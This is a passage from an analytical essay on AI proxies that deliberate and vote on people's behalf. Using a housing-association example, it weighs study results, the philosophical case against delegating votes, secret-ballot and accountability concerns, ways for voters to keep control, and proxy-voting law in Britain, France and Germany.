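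According to the paper's abstract, agents recovered 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. This figure matches a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, where agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. The share was lower on the final ratings, at 58 per cent (0.33 out of 0.57), and on the ratings people gave during the discussions, at 40 per cent (0.08 out of 0.20). On fairness, agents recovered 82 per cent of the gap and did not differ significantly from direct discussion.

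Participants generally thought that their agent had represented them accurately, though some felt it was too eager to please, and one wrote that other agents had "steamrolled" theirs. Compared with direct discussion, participants with less cooperative agents liked being represented more than other participants did. This could encourage the contest in stubbornness that the simulations suggest, because less cooperative agents also gain more influence. Eighty per cent of participants were at least moderately worried about people manipulating the process.

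#### Whether people changed their minds

Deliberation is supposed to let people reconsider their views, which is difficult if they send someone else. Participants divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their allocations changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points with direct discussion and 13.9 with agents. The difference is statistically significant but small, so people seem to have changed their minds almost as much with agents as in direct discussion.

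However, some of the movement may be noise. Few people would divide 100 points between four priorities the same way twice, even without a discussion in between. The study had no group that answered twice without deliberating, so it can't show how much of either figure came from deliberation. More movement also isn't necessarily better, since a bad argument can change people's answers too.

The participants also followed and rated their agents' discussion as it happened. Habermolt's users are usually absent, and some of them never see what their agent wrote. Ines can't learn from an argument about tourist lets that took place while she was at work unless she reads it later. The 13.9-point figure is therefore probably higher than it would be for someone who leaves the whole deliberation to a proxy.

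#### Discussions without other people

The main weakness of the study is that every other member of the group was an AI persona. The rating of 7.6 for "direct discussion" therefore can't show how people would feel about talking to their neighbours. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, but none had tried the human version in the study. Some may also have found it tiring to argue with machines. One participant said it was difficult to keep up with the bots.

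Personas may disagree less than real people, or in different ways. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98 per cent of simulated Americans thought China benefited more than the United States from trade between them. Only 42 per cent of real Americans did, and about a quarter thought both benefited equally. Anthis and colleagues used different personas, but acknowledge that theirs probably don't match any real population. A process that works smoothly among such personas could work less well in a building where a third of the members depend on income from tourists.

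Because each group had only one human, the study also can't show what happens to a real minority. The budget didn't affect anyone, and no group had a second person whose wishes the first person's agent could override. To test this, researchers could recruit whole groups of people who disagree about something that affects them, have some groups meet in person and others send agents, and ask everyone to rate the result, including the people who lost.

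## Consent, correction and the case against delegating a vote

In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants could watch their agents argue, and the budgets affected nobody. When votes are binding, a housing association or a state has to decide whether to accept proxies at all, even ones that rarely make mistakes. The case for accepting them has three premises:

1. People lack the time to consider most of the decisions that bind them.
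2. A proxy can predict what they would choose.
3. Counting more predicted choices makes outcomes fairer.

If all of these are true, people should be free to vote by proxy.

Hidalgo argues that people are short of time and attention, which better communication technology can't supply. Madrid let its citizens propose and vote on how to spend about €30 million, but only a few proposals got more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual website has asked citizens about bills in the senate for over a decade, but gets only a few thousand votes per bill. In their AI Frontiers essay, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders defend all three premises. They think that a proxy could infer many votes from a person's voting history and earlier conversations, and that equal access to proxies would give everyone a more equal say.

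None of the three fully endorses the conclusion. Hidalgo wants unofficial trials whose results bind nobody, and Schneier and Sanders describe letting an AI proxy vote as far more speculative than asking it for advice. Lavi wants every citizen's agent to vote on every law, but concedes that leaders would have to build a system that takes away their own power.

### How far the premises go

People do lack time, but software proxies aren't the only remedy. The housing association could elect a board to deal with the gutters. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, points out that professional politicians can acquire skills most citizens lack and free everyone else to do other work. Hidalgo has a good reply. If every citizen's digital twin copied the vote of their member of congress, the result would be the same as today, so his system could start there and let people take back as many decisions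 as they liked. But the lack of time is an argument for delegation in general, and it doesn't show that the delegate should be software.

Predicting people's choices has a problem that better accuracy wouldn't solve. Doctors face a similar problem when an unconscious patient can't choose a treatment. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) discusses programs that would predict the patient's choice from personal data such as emails and medical records. Relatives misjudge the patient's wishes in about a third of hypothetical cases, so a program might do better. The paper still gives more weight to an advance directive, a document in which the patient stated their wishes beforehand.

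One of their reasons is that a directive is more direct evidence. The other, which they take from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, is that the patient makes a decision by writing a directive, much as people make a promise by saying "I promise". A prediction only describes what the patient would probably decide. Ines likewise makes a decision when she casts a ballot, and a forecast of her ballot doesn't make that decision for her, even if it is correct. The argument for relying on predictions is also weaker in voting than in medicine, because a proxy can ask Ines what she wants, while nobody can ask an unconscious patient.

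Predicted votes can be less accurate for some groups than for others, and they may count people who chose not to vote. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* presents the stability of proportional voting rules as protection against inaccurate predictions. But if the result changes little when the predicted votes are wrong, those votes can't give absent voters much influence.

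So the premises support offering a proxy to people who want one and will tell it what they think, but not giving one to everybody by default. Even the narrower proposal faces serious objections.

### Voting as an act of judgement

Some critics think nobody else can do a person's voting for them. The Spanish journalist Bollero (2026), in *Que la IA no vote por ti* ("Don't let AI vote for you"), counts voting among the tasks that are our own and should not be transferable. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, include participation among six values that democracy serves. On some views, taking part in politics is part of a good life, whatever the results. A proxy could get Ines the budget she wanted without her taking any part in running the building.

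Lechterman describes a related worry, that people may feel alienated from policies that don't come from their own agency, even when those policies serve their interests. He raises it about an AI that governs alone, and admits that it's unclear how much weight the worry deserves.

Lavi compares an agent to a lawyer, who contributes expertise while working for the client's goals. People also vote as a party or a well-informed friend recommends, and few would say those people haven't voted. These replies work when the principal has already decided. If Ines tells her proxy to vote for the lift, the judgement is hers and the proxy only delivers it. But if the proxy infers her opinion on a drainage contract from her remarks about the service charge, no person has made a judgement about the contract.

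Lazar and Manuali say that democratic values matter much more when a state coerces people than when a group chooses conversational rules for a chatbot. A drainage contract is surely closer to the chatbot case. Lazar and Manuali still conclude that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, and would use them to inform public discussion instead.

### Deliberation and changes of mind

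A proxy starts from its principal's opinions, but many theorists think people form their opinions by taking part in politics. On this view, people learn through public debate which of their preferences are prejudices or mistakes. Lechterman criticises Hidalgo's proposal for neglecting this.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* is less optimistic about calm debate but reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that people develop their preferences in families, associations and political movements, while negotiating with others whose interests differ. One example is the dispute over a formula for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the discussion at first, then had to share it with patients and donor families. They took a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept. AI proxies given everyone's initial opinions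 could have compared them in an afternoon, but the participants would probably have understood each other less well.

Schneier and Sanders defend proxies but share this concern. They fear that people will lose the habit of democracy and may start to believe their proxy's account of what they think. Suppose Ines's proxy tells her every spring that she opposes the façade, and she eventually stops asking herself whether she does. The proxy would then score perfectly on a test of fidelity, because her opinion would have changed to match what it tells her.

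One reply is that a proxy takes nothing away from people who wouldn't have deliberated anyway. If Ines would have stayed at home without a proxy, having one hasn't made her miss an argument. Hidalgo adds that a "congress of avatars" could prompt debates about bills politicians haven't yet discussed. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues also changed their budgets almost as much with agents as in direct discussion, although some of that change may have been noise.

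The same study contains some evidence for the objection. Participants were more satisfied when they spoke for themselves than when an agent spoke for them, and how accurately they thought the agent had represented them explained almost none of the difference. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion". More accurate agents may therefore not give people what they value about taking part.

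*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends AI that helps citizens express their own views and understand other people's, without speaking for them. This avoids the objection but does little for members who can't come to the meeting. As a compromise, an association could offer those members a proxy that sends them the best argument against their current position before it votes.

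### Participation on paper

Low and colleagues warn that agents that misrepresent their users could distort decisions while creating the appearance of broad participation. This would undermine the legitimacy of the process, and the people affected might never notice.

Lazar and Manuali explain that legitimacy depends on what people can see. A majority vote is easy to understand, and people who see that they have lost one have a strong reason to accept the result. They add that this reason is weaker for a persistent minority, such as the thirty upper-floor members whose neighbours always vote alike. With proxies, the losers can still see the count, but they can't see how their neighbours' notes became ballots.

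Suppose the association reports that its budget passed by 58 to 42, with a turnout of 100 per cent. The full record might look like this:

| How the ballot came about | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The member voted without a proxy | 4 | 8 |
| The member checked the proxy's ballot | 8 | 12 |
| Nobody checked the proxy's ballot | 46 | 22 |
| Total | 58 | 42 |

The members who looked at the budget rejected it by 20 to 12, but it passed because of 68 ballots that nobody had read.

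Defenders of proxies can fairly answer that ordinary votes are no better. If only those 32 members had voted, a third of the building would have decided for everyone, and some of them might not have read the budget either. But with a turnout of 32 per cent, everyone could at least see that most members had not voted. An association that uses proxies should publish the breakdown as well as the total, although in a small group this could reveal how individuals voted.

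It could also require expensive proposals to win a majority of the checked ballots. That would prevent unread ballots from deciding the biggest questions, but it would return power to the members with the most free time, whose advantage proxies were meant to reduce.

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) proposes using AI to discover what a group might agree on, and warns against letting it produce binding decisions. Under that approach, the 68 ballots would be a forecast, and the association would still have to hold a vote.

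### The secret ballot

A secret ballot stops others from learning how someone voted. It also stops voters from proving how they voted, so anyone who bribes or threatens a voter can't be sure of getting the vote. A proxy's file weakens both protections. It shows why Ines votes as she does and how she will probably vote next time. A controlling partner who makes her unlock her phone could read her planned ballot, rewrite her instructions and check afterwards that the proxy followed them.

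Lavi gives two replies to the worry about privacy. The first is that armies and banks keep their most sensitive business on computers and mostly manage to protect it, so voters could too. The second is that people care less about political privacy than they used to, since many announce their opinions on social media. Lavi adds that the need for anonymity might disappear if power were spread evenly among citizens.

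Neither reply deals with coercion. Good encryption keeps out strangers, but not the partner who has Ines's password. People who post their opinions online have chosen to do so, and they aren't the ones who most need secrecy. Secrecy also can't be left to each voter's choice, because if some members could prove how they voted, an employer or relative could demand proof from the others and take a refusal as a sign of how they voted.

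Hidalgo's design would at least avoid collecting everyone's political opinions in one database. Each person would keep their data in a personal store, at home or with a provider they trust, and choose a prediction program from an open marketplace. The program would run where the data is stored, so the data would never have to leave. This limits what a single break-in or dishonest company could reveal, but it doesn't protect someone who is pressured at home.

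A secret override might help. Estonia lets people who vote online replace their vote with a later one, so someone who voted under pressure can vote again in private. Ines could similarly replace her proxy's ballot without changing the visible file. But the proxy would then have to send her false confirmations, or none at all, so she would lose one way of checking that it had voted correctly.

### Authorisation and accountability

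*Authorisation* is the permission that makes a proxy's act count as its principal's. The principal gives it beforehand and decides how far it extends. *Accountability* means that someone must afterwards explain the act to the people it affected and bear the consequences if it was wrong.

Ines's proxy can't be accountable in this sense, even if she authorises it. It can produce an explanation, but it has nothing to lose. Lazar and Manuali make a similar point about using language models to summarise public consultations. People who write bad summaries have to answer for them, and each person can write only a limited number. A model can repeat the same bias in far more summaries, and someone else has to answer for it.

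The association therefore has to name that person or company in advance. If Ines's notes say "no façade" and the proxy votes for it, the provider of the proxy seems responsible. If the notes were wrong because she never read them, she is partly responsible. It's harder to say who is responsible when the notes don't mention façades and the proxy guessed, as she had allowed it to. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* warns that people struggle to contest a decision made by an opaque algorithm, which makes it harder to settle who is at fault. A record of which notes the proxy used for each vote would help, but it would also endanger the secret ballot.

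#### Consent given once

Suppose Ines approves her proxy in January. In October a phone company offers to rent the roof for its masts, and the proxy votes to accept while she is on holiday. She has never thought about masts. It isn't obvious that her consent in January covers this vote.

A general permission should cover less when a voter gives it to an AI proxy than when she gives it to a member of parliament. Voters authorise members of parliament for years at a time, including for decisions that nobody can foresee, but members vote in public, journalists and opponents examine what they do, and thousands of constituents can together remove them. A proxy acts for one person, and if that person doesn't look at its votes, probably nobody will.

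A reasonable limit is that Ines's consent covers only the kinds of decision she could foresee when she gave it, and only for as long as she can easily withdraw it. The decision about the masts would fall outside this limit even if the proxy predicted her opinion correctly, because a prediction that she would have consented isn't consent. A major change to the proxy should also end the permission. If the provider replaces the language model in June, the program casting her votes is no longer the one she authorised.

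### Four ways to keep control

#### Asking first

The proxy could ask Ines whenever it has serious doubts or the decision is important. A simple rule combines the two. Let *p* be the probability that the proxy's planned vote is what she wants, *s* the harm to her if the vote is wrong, and *c* the trouble of answering a question. The proxy should ask if

(1 − p) × s > c.

Suppose *c* is 1. The proxy is 60 per cent sure about the colour of the bins, but a mistake would do Ines only 1 unit of harm. The expected harm is 0.4, which is less than *c*, so the proxy doesn't ask her. It is 95 per cent sure about the lift, but a mistake would do her 50 units of harm. The expected harm is 2.5, so it asks.

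The rule works only if the proxy's confidence is accurate and it has correctly identified what matters to her. Schneier and Sanders suggest that the proxy guess her answer to a new question and then check it with her, so that both learn how reliable its guesses are. They don't report testing this, and a precise estimate would take many checks. If the proxy gets 2 out of 20 guesses wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 32 per cent.

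#### Notice before the count

The proxy could instead send Ines its planned ballot a week before the count and submit it unless she objects. This requires less of her but treats her silence as consent. According to Funer and Hempeler, the proposal for the first preference predictors in medicine described three roles for a prediction. It could inform the discussion, serve as a weak default that stands unless a relative objects, or serve as a strong default that only compelling reasons can overturn. If Ines doesn't answer the notice, the proxy's ballot works as a weak default.

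The closest evidence comes from Habermolt, where few users revised an opinion despite weekly emails. The silence of the rest may not have meant consent. For important decisions, the association could reverse the default, so the proxy abstains if Ines doesn't reply.

#### Expiry dates

Hidalgo asks whether the preferences people communicate should expire, but doesn't answer. Medical research suggests that they should. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30 per cent changed their minds in ways that were hard to predict. Opinions about a service charge may be more or less stable, so the association can't use this figure to decide how long to wait before asking again.

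Different kinds of information should probably expire at different times. Ines's bad knee may stay relevant for years, while her views on a contractor could be out of date by the next invoice. A new job or flat is also a better reason to ask her again than a set date. However, people who are too busy to vote may also be too busy to renew their instructions. If their proxies then abstain, turnout falls, but the lower figure measures participation more accurately.

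#### Correcting past votes

Correcting a note usually changes only what the proxy does next. To apply the correction to earlier ballots, the proxy needs a list of the votes in which it used the note. With that list, when Ines deletes the claim that she cycles, the proxy could show her that the claim affected her ballots on the bicycle store and the courtyard gate. It could then change her ballot in any vote that is still open.

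Errors are harder to correct after a vote has closed. Suppose the façade proposal passed 51 to 49, and three members then discover that their proxies voted for it because of false notes. With their ballots corrected, it would have failed 48 to 52. The association could allow two weeks for such claims and hold a new vote if there are enough of them to change the result.

Everyone knows the result after the count, so members who dislike it have a reason to claim that their proxies made mistakes. The association should therefore accept a correction only if evidence from before the count supports it, such as an earlier message to the proxy. Habermolt's instant recalculation shows that the software is feasible, but its deliberations are not binding, so its users had little reason to cheat.

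### What election law allows

Several countries let one person cast another's vote in public elections under strict conditions. In the United Kingdom, the Representation of the People Act 2000 lets people vote by proxy if, for example, they can't reasonably be expected to reach their polling station on the day. For parliamentary elections, the proxy must be a Commonwealth or Irish citizen whom the law doesn't bar from voting. The Elections Act 2022 limits each proxy to four voters, at most two of whom may be ordinary voters living in the country.

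The French Electoral Code lets any voter appoint a proxy without giving a reason. The proxy must have the right to vote and can accept at most two appointments, only one of them made in France. The voter can cancel the appointment at any time, or vote in person if they get to the polling station before the proxy does.

Germany's Federal Elections Act allows voters to vote only once and only personally, and expressly bans voting through a representative. People who can't read or have a disability may get help with the ballot, but the helper may only carry out a choice the voter has made and expressed. Help that replaces or changes the voter's decision is illegal.

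Software can't hold a proxy under British, French or German law. Britain requires a proxy to meet citizenship rules, France requires a proxy to have the right to vote, and Germany doesn't allow proxies. Even if a legislature removed those obstacles, the British and French limits on how many people one proxy can vote for would stop a single program from voting for millions.

A commentary in The Fulcrum describes a hypothetical lawsuit over a vote an AI cast in the United States. The objecting candidate argues that the country has never adopted proxy voting, unlike the United Kingdom. The other side replies that proxies were fairly common in colonial America. The program's developers claim it is indistinguishable from the voter, and that using it is more like searching online for advice than delegating a vote.

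That comparison holds if the voter reads the advice and then marks the ballot, but not if the program casts the vote, because the voter may not even know what the choices were. The German rule on helpers makes much the same distinction.

British and French law control who casts a ballot, but not where the decision came from. A voter in Lyon could appoint a friend to vote on her behalf and ask the friend to follow a list that an AI proxy had prepared. But the friend could refuse, and she could cast ballots for at most two other voters.
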